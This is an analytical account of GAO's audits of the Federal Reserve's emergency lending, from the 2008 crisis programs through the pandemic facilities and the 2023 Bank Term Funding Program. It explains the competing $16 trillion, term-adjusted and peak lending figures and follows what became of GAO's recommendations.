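The Board's terms for the programs included protections against loss, such as haircuts and minimum credit ratings for collateral. GAO used detailed collateral records from the Term Auction Facility and the Primary Dealer Credit Facility to check whether the Reserve Banks had applied these protections. In the dealer facility, the haircut was wrong in about 2 percent of cases. Of the facility's 1,376 loans, 50 had less collateral than the rules required, and the total shortfall was about 0.1 percent of the amount lent.

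GAO could not complete one of its tests. The two clearing banks sometimes priced the same types of assets differently, and GAO could not tell why from the available records, so it could not determine how much the price differences affected the shortfall in collateral. A haircut protects the lender only if the price is accurate. If a clearing bank values a bond at $100 when it is worth $80, a 10 percent haircut still allows a loan of $90.

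None of the closed programs had lost money, and the New York Fed did not expect losses on the loans still outstanding. But a very risky loan can still be repaid, so GAO also examined whether the Fed had known how much it could lose if conditions got worse. In January 2009, the New York Fed estimated that losses on the Commercial Paper Funding Facility could reach about $35 billion in a severe downturn, nearly three times the bank's own capital at the time. It made no such estimates for the Term Auction Facility or the two main programs for primary dealers, and the Boston Reserve Bank made none for the money market fund program it ran. The Board had no estimate of the combined losses it might face on all the programs when it decided whether to create or change one.

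New York Fed staff told GAO that the estimates were unnecessary because the haircuts already provided a cushion. GAO answered that the haircuts reflected past price movements, not the price falls that happen in a crisis. The staff did produce a rough daily figure for how far a borrower's collateral might fall short in a crisis, but they did not treat it as a forecast of losses. The figure assumed the New York Fed would sell the collateral immediately at very low prices, whereas the bank could wait to sell.

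GAO had the better argument. The Fed already required the largest banks it supervised to estimate their losses under bad conditions, both for each trading partner and in total. Any estimate for the emergency programs would have been rough, but one fall in asset prices could have caused losses in several programs at once, and reports on each program would not have shown the combined effect.

The New York Fed was also short of staff for this work. Its credit risk group had about ten employees when the crisis began. The division that replaced it had about 24 by October 2009, when many of the programs were winding down.

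### Equal treatment of borrowers

To test for favoritism, GAO compared the Reserve Banks' loans with the published terms. Eligible borrowers in a program could generally borrow at the same interest rate, against the same kinds of collateral and with the same haircuts. GAO found few errors, and they did not appear to favor any particular institution.

The rules help explain why about 65 percent of the Term Auction Facility's lending went to American branches, agencies and subsidiaries of foreign institutions. Federal law requires Reserve Banks to give American branches and agencies of foreign banks equal access to the discount window, and the Board interpreted this requirement as covering the Term Auction Facility. Board officials had also expected these branches to borrow heavily because they were short of dollars.

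The Reserve Banks treated some eligible borrowers differently. A Reserve Bank could exclude a bank from the Term Auction Facility if it doubted that the bank would remain sound until the loan was due. Reserve Banks restricted access for at least 30 institutions on these grounds. Some could bid for 28-day loans but not 84-day loans, while others could not take part at all. Board staff warned GAO that the count might be too low, because some Reserve Banks may not have recorded every restriction.

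Restricting weak banks was sensible, but the Reserve Banks had no specific rules for doing it. In a memo of November 30, 2007, before the first auction, Fed staff had suggested that such rules could be developed, but nobody developed them during the crisis. Each Reserve Bank used its own judgment, so the Cleveland Reserve Bank might have excluded one bank while the Dallas Reserve Bank lent to another in equally poor condition. The Fed had never analyzed whether the restrictions were consistent, and its records were too incomplete for a full analysis.

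The New York Fed also placed special restrictions on two of the twenty primary dealers, applying larger haircuts to both and limiting how much one of them could borrow. Staff told GAO that they had made these decisions case by case and that written guidelines might not cover every situation in which a restriction was necessary. But the New York Fed did have written criteria for restricting access to the Commercial Paper Funding Facility, one of which was a significant chance that the borrower would default within three to six months. So it could write such rules during a crisis, even if they left some room for judgment.

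### Three decisions without a full record

In three cases, the Fed gave help beyond a program's usual terms, and GAO could not find a complete record of why it did so or who approved it.

**Loans to affiliates of four dealers.** The Primary Dealer Credit Facility was open only to primary dealers, not to other companies in their corporate groups. In September and November 2008, the Board used Section 13(3) to let the New York Fed lend on similar terms to the London securities subsidiaries of Merrill Lynch, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup. It also authorized loans to American securities subsidiaries of the first three. These loans peaked at $41 billion.

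Board officials told GAO that the loans were not legally part of the facility. They said the Board had made separate decisions to help these four dealers and used the facility only as a convenient way to carry them out. Each decision therefore needed its own legal basis. A law passed in October 2008 also required the Board to publicly report its justification for each use of Section 13(3). The Board gave short descriptions in its report on the dealer facility and in an April 2009 update. It had explained in a press release on September 21, 2008, that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley needed support while they became bank holding companies, and that Merrill Lynch would get a similar arrangement.

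When GAO asked for more, officials cited strain in financial markets and their fear that the dealers might fail. They said the Board had not written detailed memos for every use of Section 13(3). They could not provide any document explaining why the Board had chosen affiliates of these four dealers in particular.

**The AIG conduit.** A conduit is a company set up to hold assets and finance them by selling short-term debt. Several conduits sold their debt to the Commercial Paper Funding Facility. In January 2009, the Board changed the rules to exclude conduits that had been inactive before the facility existed, because it wanted the facility to replace normal funding only temporarily. The New York Fed found that the new rule would probably have excluded three conduits already using the facility.

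New York Fed staff decided that the rule applied only to new applicants, but they encouraged the three conduits to borrow less. Two of them left within a few months. The third, sponsored by AIG, kept borrowing similar amounts until a week before the facility closed in February 2010. Staff told GAO that this was part of their plan for the AIG rescue, under which AIG was reducing other, larger debts to the facility. They said they had kept Board staff informed. The Board had documented the reasons for the new rule, but neither the Board nor the New York Fed could readily produce a document supporting the decision to let the AIG conduit stay.

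The Fed had designed its swap lines to support many banks in a country at once, but on October 16, 2008, the Swiss National Bank announced that it would use swap dollars to help pay for the rescue of a single bank, UBS. It planned to create a company to buy up to $60 billion of assets that UBS could not easily sell, much as the New York Fed had done for Bear Stearns with Maiden Lane. From December 2008 through June 2009, the amounts it drew for this purpose generally did not exceed about $13 billion.

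Board staff acknowledged that this was an unusual use of the swap lines. They told GAO that members of the FOMC's subcommittee on foreign currency had considered the plan informally before the announcement. The members thought it would help calm the dollar markets and regarded the Swiss National Bank as a very reliable borrower. According to the staff, the Fed's procedures did not require this consultation, and New York Fed staff said their agreement with the Swiss National Bank allowed such a use. But Board staff could not provide any record that anyone had considered it.

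### What a written reason lets an auditor test

GAO criticized the record in all three cases but did not claim that any of the decisions was wrong. It judged the record on the dealer affiliates against the conditions in Section 13(3) and the Board's duty to report its justification. For AIG and UBS, it used the federal government's internal control standards, under which only people with the proper authority should approve significant transactions. An auditor can apply these criteria without knowing whether UBS would have collapsed.

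A reason written at the time is better evidence than an explanation given two years later, because its author did not yet know the outcome. It can also help an auditor check for favoritism. If the Board had written that it was helping the four dealers because their affiliates could no longer borrow overnight, GAO could have asked whether any other dealer's affiliate was in the same position. The Board referred only generally to strained markets, which affected every dealer, so GAO had little to compare.

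An auditor who asks for reasons can still end up judging them. GAO wrote that without fuller documents, how the loans to the affiliates met the legal requirements "remains unclear". The Board could reply that it had already given a reason: circumstances were unusual and exigent, which hardly anyone would have denied in September 2008. From the Board's point of view, GAO was asking for a better reason.

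Suppose the Board had written a single page stating that the affiliates could not borrow from other banks, that they had adequate collateral and that their failure would spread to other firms. An auditor could check whether the page addressed each condition in the law and whether the Board had evidence for its claims about borrowing and collateral. An auditor who objected that the failure would not have spread would be second-guessing the Board. Asking why the Board had picked these four affiliates falls between checking and second-guessing. It is a fair question about equal treatment, but the answer may depend on a guess about which firms were closest to failing.

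The AIG case raises a similar problem. The New York Fed had to interpret whether a new rule applied to existing borrowers, and its answer was reasonable. But staff then encouraged all three conduits to borrow less, and only AIG's kept borrowing at about the same level. GAO asked whether the right people at the Board had approved this exception and concluded that this was unclear. It did not ask whether AIG deserved the exception.

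### The seven recommendations and the Board's reply

GAO addressed its recommendations to the chairman of the Federal Reserve Board, who was to direct staff at the Board and the Reserve Banks to do the following:

1. **Emergency contracts:** revise purchasing policies so that staff seek as much competition as possible, limit contracts awarded without competition to the length of the emergency, and document their efforts to promote competition.
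2. **Staff conflicts:** consider, during the planned review of the codes of conduct, whether the experience of the crisis called for changes, including changes on investments in nonbank companies that received help.
3. **Contractor conflicts:** complete a comprehensive policy for the New York Fed, which could require riskier contractors to provide a written plan for handling conflicts and certify that they were following it.
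4. **Riskier borrowers:** give Reserve Banks more specific guidance on restricting banks and dealers that would otherwise be eligible, and on documenting these decisions.
5. **Possible losses:** document a plan for estimating and tracking losses under worse economic conditions, within and across all emergency programs, and for using the estimates in policy decisions.
6. **Written justifications:** set out, in the new regulations on Section 13(3), how the Board would document its justification for each use of that power.
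7. **Approvals:** put in writing which program decisions and risks the Reserve Banks had to bring to the Board, the FOMC or other designated officials.

GAO sent a draft to the Board and the New York and Boston Reserve Banks for comment. In a one-page reply printed in GAO's report, the Board agreed to give the recommendations "serious attention" and to "strongly consider" how best to respond. It also agreed that the recommendations would help the Fed deal with future crises, and said that it and the Reserve Banks were already working on some of the problems.

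The reply was friendly, but the Board did not promise to carry out any particular recommendation. During the audit, Fed staff had argued against two of the ideas behind the recommendations. They did not think it useful to estimate possible losses for every program, and they believed the existing conflict-of-interest rules were flexible enough. GAO's summary of the reply mentions neither objection.

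### Was the audit too narrow?

The audit gave no verdict on the rescues. GAO presented the results in October 2011 to a House subcommittee chaired by Ron Paul, the Texas congressman who led the Audit the Fed campaign. Its list of topics included the five subjects it had tested and omitted even the Board's stated reasons for the programs.

The lack of losses is also only a partial measure of what the programs cost. The Fed accepted risks that private lenders would not take. A bank that borrows at 2 percent when private lenders would have charged 6 receives a valuable benefit, even if it repays the loan in full. Congress did not ask GAO to estimate that benefit.

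The audit still did more than check the bookkeeping. By December 2010, the public already had the borrowers' names and loan terms. GAO added facts that nobody could have worked out from those lists, such as the $35 billion loss estimate, the unrecorded restrictions on weak banks and the missing explanation for the loans to dealer affiliates. These facts are useful even to someone arguing about whether the lending was wise.

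Congress set most of the audit's limits, including the one that kept GAO from judging the decisions to lend. But GAO examined conflicts of interest less fully than Congress had allowed. Section 1109 covered the conflicts themselves, but GAO chose to evaluate the New York Fed's policies for managing them and declined to judge the waivers. For the waiver given to the official with investments in AIG and General Electric, GAO had the ethics officer's written reasons and published federal guidance to compare them with. It could have said whether that waiver was justified without taking a position on the AIG rescue.

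## Reporting the sums: what the $16 trillion figure measures

GAO's 2011 report contains three figures for the size of the emergency lending: $16.115 trillion, $1.139 trillion and a peak of more than $1 trillion. All three come from Fed data and differ mainly in how GAO counted. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, whose amendment ordered the audit, publicized the largest figure, and critics of the Fed were still quoting it in 2019.

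### Three ways to count the same loans

The $16.115 trillion figure is the sum of every loan under six broad programs from December 2007 to July 2010. In GAO's example, a dealer borrows $10 billion overnight from the Primary Dealer Credit Facility and renews the loan every day for 30 business days. This adds $300 billion to the sum, although the dealer never owes more than $10 billion. A bank that borrows $10 billion from the Term Auction Facility for a month adds only $10 billion.

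To account for how long each loan lasted, GAO also calculated a term-adjusted amount by multiplying the loan's size by the number of days it ran and dividing by 365. A one-day loan of $10 billion comes to about $27 million, and 30 of them come to about $0.82 billion. Borrowing $10 billion for 30 days therefore counts the same as borrowing $0.82 billion for a year. The term-adjusted total for the six programs is $1.139 trillion.

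That calculation assumes each loan lasts one day. GAO counted calendar days, so an overnight loan made on a Friday lasts until Monday and counts as three days. Thirty business days span six weeks, or 42 calendar days, which raises the result to about $1.15 billion.

The peak is the most that borrowers owed at any one time. It is close to the term-adjusted total only by coincidence. If every borrower had kept the same loans for twice as long, the term-adjusted total would have doubled, but the peak might not have changed.

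The peak also depends on which programs one includes. Credit under Section 13(3) alone peaked at $710 billion in November 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Fed puts the peak for all its liquidity programs at about $1.5 trillion, in December 2008. GAO's chart of outstanding loans leaves out the swap lines, which probably explains most of the difference between its peak and the Fed's.

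### How term adjustment changes the picture

The table compares the three measures for each program, in billions of dollars. The peak for the dealer credit facility excludes loans to dealers' affiliates, which GAO listed separately.

| Program | Sum of all loans | Term-adjusted sum | Peak outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term Auction Facility | 3,818 | 474 | 493 |
| Primary Dealer Credit Facility | 8,951 | 35 | 130 |
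| Term Securities Lending Facility | 2,319 | 179 | 236 |
| Commercial Paper Funding Facility | 738 | 183 | 348 |
| Asset-Backed Commercial Paper Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility | 217 | 29 | 152 |
| Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility | 71 | 240 | 48 |
| Total | 16,115 | 1,139 | Over 1,000 |

The Primary Dealer Credit Facility accounts for about 56 percent of the sum of all loans but only about 3 percent of the term-adjusted sum, because it lent overnight. The Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility's share rises from less than half a percent to 21 percent after the adjustment, because its loans ran for years.

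Term adjustment also changes the ranking of borrowers. Citigroup leads the unadjusted list with $2.5 trillion, about $2 trillion of it from the overnight dealer facility. After adjustment, those overnight loans come to $8 billion, and Bank of America takes first place with $67 billion, mostly from Term Auction Facility loans that lasted a month or three months. Morgan Stanley drops from second place to sixteenth, and Bear Stearns drops from sixth to outside the top twenty.

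Term adjustment introduces its own error, because GAO used each loan's original length even if the borrower repaid early. The error is large for the asset-backed securities facility, whose loans peaked at $48 billion and had fallen to $13 billion by the end of June 2011. *A Detailed Look at the Fed's Crisis Response by Funding Facility* (Felkerson, 2012) gives March 2015 as the due date of the last loans. Even if borrowers had owed $48 billion from the first loan in March 2009 until June 2011, and $13 billion from then until March 2015, the term-adjusted amount would have been less than $160 billion. GAO's figure of $240 billion for the facility is therefore at least $80 billion too high, and so is its total of $1.139 trillion.

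### Who quoted the $16 trillion

Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced the audit's results in a July 2011 press release. *The Fed Audit* described "$16 trillion in secret loans" to American and foreign banks and businesses, and quoted Sanders calling the sum "total financial assistance". The number matches GAO's table, but the release doesn't mention that the table counts every renewal as a new loan. Six months earlier, in *Sanders Seeks More Fed Lending Details*, his office had put the emergency loans at $3.3 trillion.

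The figure isn't a complete total either, because it leaves out the swap lines and the rescues of Bear Stearns and AIG. The sum of every transaction would be more than $16 trillion, though borrowers owed much less than that.

The release also reported that JPMorgan Chase had received more than $390 billion in assistance while its chief executive was a director of the New York Fed. GAO's figure for JPMorgan is $391 billion unadjusted and $31 billion adjusted for term. Of the $391 billion, $111 billion came from the program for money market funds. GAO treated JPMorgan as an intermediary for those funds and left these loans out of its rankings. These adjustments make the sum much smaller, but they don't remove the conflict of interest that Sanders was pointing to.

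The emergency lending was partly secret. The Fed published the programs' balances every week but released the borrowers' names only after Congress and the courts compelled it to, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Bernanke criticizes news reports on Fed’s emergency lending* (2011).

*First Federal Reserve Audit Reveals Trillions in Secret Bailouts* (2011), from the news agency IPS, opened with $16 trillion in bailouts and soon afterwards quoted a passage that put the emergency loans at "more than a trillion dollars". The New American, a conservative magazine, compared the $16 trillion with the annual output of the American economy, which was under $15 trillion. That comparison doesn't work because the total depends on the length of the loans. If the Fed had replaced each overnight loan to a dealer with two 12-hour loans, the dealer facility's sum would have doubled to almost $18 trillion,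 even though dealers would have owed no more at any time.

Eight years later, Wall Street on Parade's *Bernie, It's Time to Audit the New York Fed* (2019) cited the $16 trillion figure in calling for a new audit.

A bipartisan letter to the Fed in 2014 used a different total. Senators Elizabeth Warren and David Vitter and other members of Congress wrote that the Fed had provided over $13 trillion in emergency loans and that these loans were long-term, according to *House and Senate Members Ask Fed to Tighten Emergency Lending Proposals* (Jim Hamilton's blog, 2014). The two claims are inconsistent, because the $13 trillion total counts each renewal as a new loan. One can fairly describe months of daily renewals as a single long loan, since the borrower has the money the whole time, but counting that loan only once gives a total far below $13 trillion.

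### Bloomberg's $7.77 trillion and the Levy Institute's $29 trillion

In late November 2011, Bloomberg Markets magazine reported that big banks had earned an estimated $13 billion after the Fed "committed" $7.77 trillion to rescuing the financial system as of March 2009. Fox Business, in *Bernanke Fires Back at Media Over Reports on Fed Emergency Lending*, kept that wording. The figure added up guarantees and lending limits, so it measured how much the Fed had said it might provide, including money that nobody borrowed.

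The distinction soon got lost. Reuters (2011) referred to reports that the Fed "had lent" banks $7.77 trillion or more. A one-page summary from the Levy Economics Institute (2011), a research organization in New York State, listed $1.2 trillion, $7.7 trillion, $16 trillion and $29 trillion as competing estimates of the funding the Fed had provided. But the $7.7 trillion was a total of limits and the $16 trillion was a sum of loans, so comparing them could not show whether either was correct.

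The $29 trillion figure came from *$29,000,000,000,000* (2011), a working paper by James Felkerson, a graduate student at the University of Missouri–Kansas City. Felkerson added up every transaction in the Fed's unusual programs. He argued that each one marked an occasion when private markets could not or would not do their normal work. He wrongly called the result "total spending", since borrowers had repaid most of the money.

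Felkerson's method resembles GAO's unadjusted sum, and the two have nearly identical figures for most programs. His final total of $29.8 trillion is larger mainly because he included more programs. The swap lines added about $10.1 trillion, roughly three-quarters of the difference. Purchases of mortgage-backed securities added $1.85 trillion, although the Fed also sold such securities and its net purchases were $1.25 trillion. Another $802 billion came from a program that lent to AIG against securities and never had more than $21 billion outstanding.

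Felkerson's reason for adding up transactions has some merit. A dealer that has to return to the Fed every morning for a month is in serious trouble, and the peak amount outstanding doesn't show how long the trouble lasted. But his sum doesn't measure duration consistently. If a bank and a dealer were both unable to borrow privately for 28 days, the bank might take one 28-day loan from the Fed, which would be counted once, while the dealer's overnight loans would be counted about 20 times.

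Felkerson was more careful in the 2012 version of the study. He replaced "bailout" with "crisis response" in the title and explained that a $1 loan renewed every morning for a year would count as $365. He reported that the amount outstanding peaked at $1.717 trillion on December 10, 2008, and wrote that the right measure depends on the question. The working paper had already described the three measures, but its title used only the largest.

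### The Fed's objections

On December 6, 2011, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke sent senior members of Congress a staff memo, which the news agency MNI reprinted. The memo called estimates of $7.7 trillion, $16 trillion and $24 trillion "wildly inaccurate" and said that credit outstanding under the liquidity programs had never exceeded about $1.5 trillion.

The staff compared the higher totals to a family that takes out a $200,000 mortgage and refinances it two years later. Nobody would say the family had borrowed $400,000. In another example, a bank lends $1,000 for a year as a single loan, as 12 consecutive monthly loans, or as 365 consecutive daily loans. The loans add up to $1,000, $12,000 or $365,000, but the borrower has the use of $1,000 throughout. GAO's term adjustment gives $1,000 in all three cases.

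The Fed is right that these totals don't show how much anyone owed, but the three arrangements are not quite the same. A lender that renews a loan daily can refuse to renew it if the borrower gets into trouble, an option it gives up if it promises the money for a year. Term adjustment doesn't account for this difference either.

GAO added up the loans correctly and explained in the text what the sum meant, so "wildly inaccurate" is also the wrong description of the $16 trillion. The memo attributed the figure only to "others", though its second part, also reprinted by MNI, cited GAO as having verified that borrowers had repaid nearly all of the assistance or were on track to do so.

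In the memo, the Fed's staff also complained that some estimates treated possible lending as actual lending. The asset-backed securities facility, for example, had authority to lend $200 billion, but according to the memo its total lending never exceeded $70 billion. The $70 billion is roughly the sum of all the facility's loans, which GAO put at $71 billion. The most outstanding at any one time was $48 billion. The staff therefore used a sum of loans while arguing against adding up loans. The sum was not misleading here because the facility's loans ran for years and few borrowers would have renewed them.

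Bloomberg News (2011) published a point-by-point response and stood by its reporting. The Fed's peak of $1.5 trillion doesn't refute the article if it is read as a claim about commitments, since a lender can promise far more than it lends. The Levy researchers also replied, in *Bernanke’s 29 Trillion Dollar Fib Exposed* on the Multiplier Effect blog. They defended the cumulative measure but gave the memo's peak as $1.2 trillion instead of about $1.5 trillion.

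### Which measure answers which question

At any given moment, the Fed could have lost at most the amount outstanding plus commitments that borrowers could still have drawn on, such as those to Citigroup and Bank of America. The Fed also held collateral, which could have reduced its losses.

The term-adjusted amount is the best of the three measures of the extent of support, since it reflects both the size of a loan and how long the borrower had the money. The choice of measure greatly affects any estimate of the subsidy. Suppose the dealer in GAO's example paid an interest rate four percentage points lower than private lenders would have charged. On a term-adjusted $0.82 billion, the dealer saved about $33 million. Applying the same four points to $300 billion would give a saving of $12 billion, which is more than the dealer owed at any time.

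The number of transactions helps show how much work the Reserve Banks had to do and how often something could go wrong. GAO reported the dealer credit facility's collateral shortfall as a share of the sum of all the facility's loans. This was a sensible use of the sum because staff had to apply the rules afresh to each loan.

GAO did a good deal to prevent misunderstanding. It put "not term-adjusted" in the table's title, explained the $300 billion example just before the table, and printed the adjusted table on the next page. Its summary of the report gave only the peak. But in the table's bottom row, GAO added the totals for the overnight dealer facility to those for programs that made longer loans, even though it had warned that they were not directly comparable. Anyone could copy the resulting $16.115 trillion without the explanation. GAO could have left out the grand total or printed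 the term-adjusted total beside it.

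## Following up: the recommendations and the audits of later programs

GAO lists six of its seven 2011 recommendations as implemented and one as open. It has since examined the Fed's emergency lending twice more, after the pandemic began in 2020 and after two large banks failed in 2023. In 2020 the Reserve Banks again started lending before they had finished writing their procedures.

### What became of the seven recommendations

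GAO keeps a public record of how agencies respond to its recommendations and decides itself when to close each one. The table summarizes GAO's entries for the seven recommendations from 2011.

| Recommendation | What the Fed did | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency contracts | Revised the purchasing guidelines for all Reserve Banks | June 2013 | Implemented |
| Staff conflicts | Revised its limits on stock ownership by staff and directors | July 2011 | Implemented |
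| Contractor conflicts | Revised the New York Fed's purchasing policy | August 2013 | Implemented |
| Riskier borrowers | Published fixed terms for each pandemic facility | 2020 | Implemented |
| Possible losses | Estimated losses under bad conditions when designing facilities, then reviewed expected losses quarterly | From 2020 | Implemented |
| Written justifications | Issued a rule on Section 13(3) lending | December 2015 | Implemented |
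| Approvals | Gave GAO no new information when last asked, in June 2021 | – | Open |

The 2013 purchasing guidelines follow GAO's advice closely. They cover how long an emergency contract may run and when a Reserve Bank may continue it. Staff must also record why they did not hold a normal competition and what they did to promote competition.

The case for closing the recommendation on contractor conflicts is weaker. GAO had asked for a comprehensive policy on conflicts, but the changes it cites are a time limit on emergency contracts and a suggested clause letting the New York Fed end a contract once the emergency is over. These changes help with competition and cost, but a shorter contract doesn't remove a firm's conflict of interest between the New York Fed and its other clients.

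GAO's recommendation on staff conflicts of interest was easy to satisfy because it asked the Fed only to consider the lessons of the crisis. The Fed barred most employees from owning stock in most savings and loan holding companies because the Dodd-Frank Act had expanded its supervisory authority. GAO cites no new restriction covering other companies that might need emergency loans.

GAO closed the recommendation on riskier borrowers because the Reserve Banks no longer had the discretion that had worried it. Fed officials said the banks had to follow each pandemic facility's published terms and could not waive them. GAO concluded that there was "no risk of inconsistent treatment", which is too strong, since staff can apply a fixed rule inconsistently by mistake. In the Main Street Lending Program, which supported loans to small and midsize businesses, the Fed had also moved much of the discretion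 from the Reserve Banks to private lenders. These lenders used their own standards to decide which eligible companies got a loan, so one could approve a company that another would have refused.

The loss estimates were an improvement on 2008. Fed staff tested how much some facilities could lose at full capacity, assuming default rates worse than any in the historical comparisons, and used the results to decide how much Treasury money each one needed. GAO had also asked for estimates of severe losses across all the programs. It accepted the Fed's year-end financial statements as meeting that request, but the loss allowances in such statements measure probable losses, not the losses a severe downturn would cause.

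The open recommendation concerns which decisions need approval from the Board or the FOMC. It is the recommendation most relevant to the AIG conduit and the Swiss rescue of UBS.

### The Fed's rule for emergency lending

The Dodd-Frank Act required the Board to write a rule for Section 13(3) lending, and the Board added one to its Regulation A in December 2015. According to GAO's *Federal Reserve Lending Programs* (2020), the Board must review market conditions at least every six months to decide whether a facility is still needed. The Board can extend one beyond a year only if at least five governors find that unusual and exigent circumstances continue and the Treasury Secretary agrees. The interest rate must be higher than borrowers would pay in normal times but low enough to help in a crisis.

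Dodd-Frank also requires the Board to report to Congress on each use of Section 13(3), including its justification, the recipients, the amounts and the main terms. The Board must then update Congress every 30 days on each facility's balance, collateral and expected losses.

In July 2020 the Board voted to extend most of the pandemic facilities. Staff had prepared an analysis of borrowing costs, use of the facilities and unemployment claims, which GAO reviewed. GAO had found no comparable document for the 2008 loans to dealers' affiliates.

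In 2020 the Board still gave general reasons for using Section 13(3): disrupted markets, less available credit, a greater need for credit and higher business spending. Such reasons are easier to accept for a facility open to a whole class of borrowers than for loans to four chosen firms.

### GAO's duty to audit the pandemic facilities

The Board authorized 13 facilities between March and September 2020. Nine had support from the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law of March 2020, which gave the Treasury at least $454 billion to back Fed lending. The Treasury invested some of this money in the companies the Fed created to make loans and buy assets, so that the Treasury would absorb losses before the Fed did.

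Section 4026(f) of the CARES Act required GAO to report on this support within nine months and then every year, until the year after the last loan or investment is no longer outstanding. GAO also included the four facilities without CARES Act money in its first two reports, to cover the Fed's whole response. It has published six reports, in December 2020, October 2021, December of 2022, 2023 and 2024, and June 2026. The sixth came 18 months after the fifth, although the law requires annual reports.

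GAO began the first audit in March 2020, before most of the facilities had opened. It could also examine questions that subsection (f) of section 714 does not cover, including whether the lending had helped.

### Did the facilities help?

For the first report, GAO's staff read the facilities' terms and the Fed's internal reviews, interviewed officials and business groups, and collected data on credit markets. On March 17, 2020, when the Fed announced a new Commercial Paper Funding Facility, companies with high credit ratings were paying 1.52 percentage points above the benchmark rate on short-term debt. That premium had been below 0.54 points before the pandemic, and it had returned to that level by September 2020.

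This comparison doesn't show that the facility caused the recovery, because the Fed was also using monetary policy and changing regulations to support credit. GAO's *Federal Reserve Lending Programs* (2021) concluded that the corporate facilities had "likely" helped restore confidence but that their effect was difficult to separate from everything else.

By November 15, 2020, borrowers had used $24.1 billion of the possible $1.95 trillion in the nine CARES Act facilities, or 1.2 percent. Their total use eventually reached about $41 billion. Banks, local governments and small-business groups told GAO that the terms of some facilities discouraged borrowers. Fed officials said they had designed the facilities as a backstop, which few borrowers would need while private credit was available.

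GAO reported both explanations for the low use without choosing between them. The amount lent does not show whether borrowers stayed away because private lenders had regained confidence, which would be a success, or because the terms were too strict, which would be a failure.

### Late reviews and missing procedures

The Board's Division of Reserve Bank Operations and Payment Systems oversaw the facilities. GAO relied heavily on the division's reviews of the facilities' controls, much as it had relied on Deloitte's work in 2011.

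The division planned to start reviewing each facility within 45 days of the Board's authorization, but it missed this target every time. Officials said that some facilities had taken time to begin lending and that staff had spaced out the reviews to make better use of their resources. The division finished the reviews in December 2020, shortly before the CARES Act facilities stopped lending.

The reviews found the controls adequate overall but listed 18 improvements, mostly more complete written procedures. Some Reserve Bank officials said they had first focused on getting help to businesses quickly. GAO had heard much the same explanation in 2011. It was reasonable for the Main Street program, which was new, but weaker for the three facilities revived from 2008, because Fed staff already knew how to run them. GAO did not say how many of the 18 improvements concerned each facility.

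GAO's *Federal Reserve Lending Programs* (2022) reports that the Reserve Banks had made all 18 improvements by September 2022. By then the division had asked for two more, one to document a facility's risk assessments and one to test the model a facility used to judge credit risk. The trade news site regreport.info (2023) reported that the division had found no others as of September 2023. The division did not close the item on the credit model until April 2026, more than five years after the last CARES Act facility stopped lending.

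GAO found that the division's plans for monitoring the facilities generally met federal standards for internal control. It made no new recommendations to the Fed in its 2020, 2021, 2022 or 2026 reports.

### Main Street's borrowers and losses

Under the Main Street program, banks made five-year loans to businesses and nonprofits, and a company set up by the Fed bought 95 percent of each loan. In 2021 GAO surveyed a sample of the businesses that had borrowed, and 266 of them, or 42 percent, gave usable answers. GAO estimated that 88 percent of borrowers considered the program very important to staying in operation. That figure doesn't show how many could have borrowed elsewhere, and the survey left out companies that had applied but didn't get a loan.

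The survey also showed that women owned about 8.5 percent of the businesses that borrowed, compared with 19.9 percent of all American businesses. GAO did not establish why, and the survey can't show whether women applied less often or banks turned them down more often.

The program's losses were small at first, at about $4 million by June 2021 and $45 million by September 2022. Borrowers owed no principal until the third year, when 15 percent came due, with another 15 percent due in the fourth year and the remaining 70 percent at the end. As of August 31, 2024, more than 99 percent of the loans were current, according to regreport.info's *Nearly half of all loans made for COVID-19 era programs repaid* (2024). But GAO warned that year that the large final payments, due from mid-2025, could worsen loan performance.

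GAO's *Federal Reserve Lending Programs* (2026) covers the period when the loans came due. More than 300 were still active a month before their due dates, and about 70 percent of those borrowers could not make the final payment on time. Fed officials pointed out that many stronger borrowers had probably refinanced and left the program earlier.

By January 5, 2026, borrowers had fully repaid 1,277 of the program's 1,830 loans. Another 251 were overdue but had not yet caused a loss. The rest, about one in six of all the loans, had lost money. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, which ran the program, had written off $1.3 billion and had sold loans originally worth $1.4 billion back to the banks at a loss.

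Adding those two figures would overstate the losses, because the banks paid an average of about 50 cents for each dollar still owed. The program probably lost no more than about $0.7 billion on the sales. Total losses will still probably exceed the $1.4 billion the Fed expected in September 2022. The Fed had set aside a larger allowance, $2.5 billion, in June 2021.

For the 2026 report, GAO's staff went to the Boston Reserve Bank and tested the records of individual loans, instead of using totals supplied by the bank as they had for the 2022 report. They used these records to look for patterns in who repaid, and found that loans to the largest companies performed best. The median interest rate on the loans had risen from about 3.1 percent to 8.5 percent by December 2023, and each additional percentage point was associated with an 18 percent higher risk that a loan would go bad in a given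 month. GAO cautioned that its model did not identify causes.

The CARES Act facilities held about $19.3 billion in September 2021, $15.2 billion a year later, about $12 billion in September 2023 according to GAO's fourth report, and $4.7 billion in September 2024. By early January 2026, only Main Street loans remained, worth $672 million after an allowance for expected losses.

The Fed has told Congress that it expects no loss of its own on the Main Street program because fees, interest and then the Treasury's money cover the losses. Taxpayers therefore directly bear any losses that the program's income doesn't cover. The Treasury put $102.5 billion into the nine facilities, and the Fed had returned about $100.5 billion by September 2025.

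### The 2023 Bank Term Funding Program

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed between March 10 and 12, 2023. The Board used Section 13(3) to create the Bank Term Funding Program, which lent to other banks. In a report that spring, GAO examined why the Fed and the Treasury had set up the program, why the Treasury had agreed to protect the Fed against losses on it, and how much banks had used it. Banks owed the program about $74 billion on April 19.

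The Federal Deposit Insurance Act separately required GAO to review the government's decision to protect all deposits at the two failed banks. No requirement like the CARES Act's annual one applied to the lending program. GAO's power to examine that program appears to rest on subsection (f), which permits but doesn't require an audit.

GAO reported within about two months of the program's creation, which left time for little more than setting out the agencies' case. Federal Financial Analytics (2023), a consultancy, observed that the report largely described the facts and the agencies' stated reasons. The consultancy expected more reports because GAO had called this one preliminary.

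The Fed sent Congress monthly updates on the program. The last of these, the Federal Reserve's *Periodic Report* (2025), is dated April 10, 2025.

### What changed after 2011

| | 2011 audit | Audits of the 2020 facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Began after most programs had closed | Began in March 2020, while facilities were opening |
| Access | Fed documents, loan data and interviews | The same, plus a borrower survey and market data |
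| Scope | Controls, contractors, conflicts, collateral and fairness | Controls, effects on credit markets, borrowers and losses |
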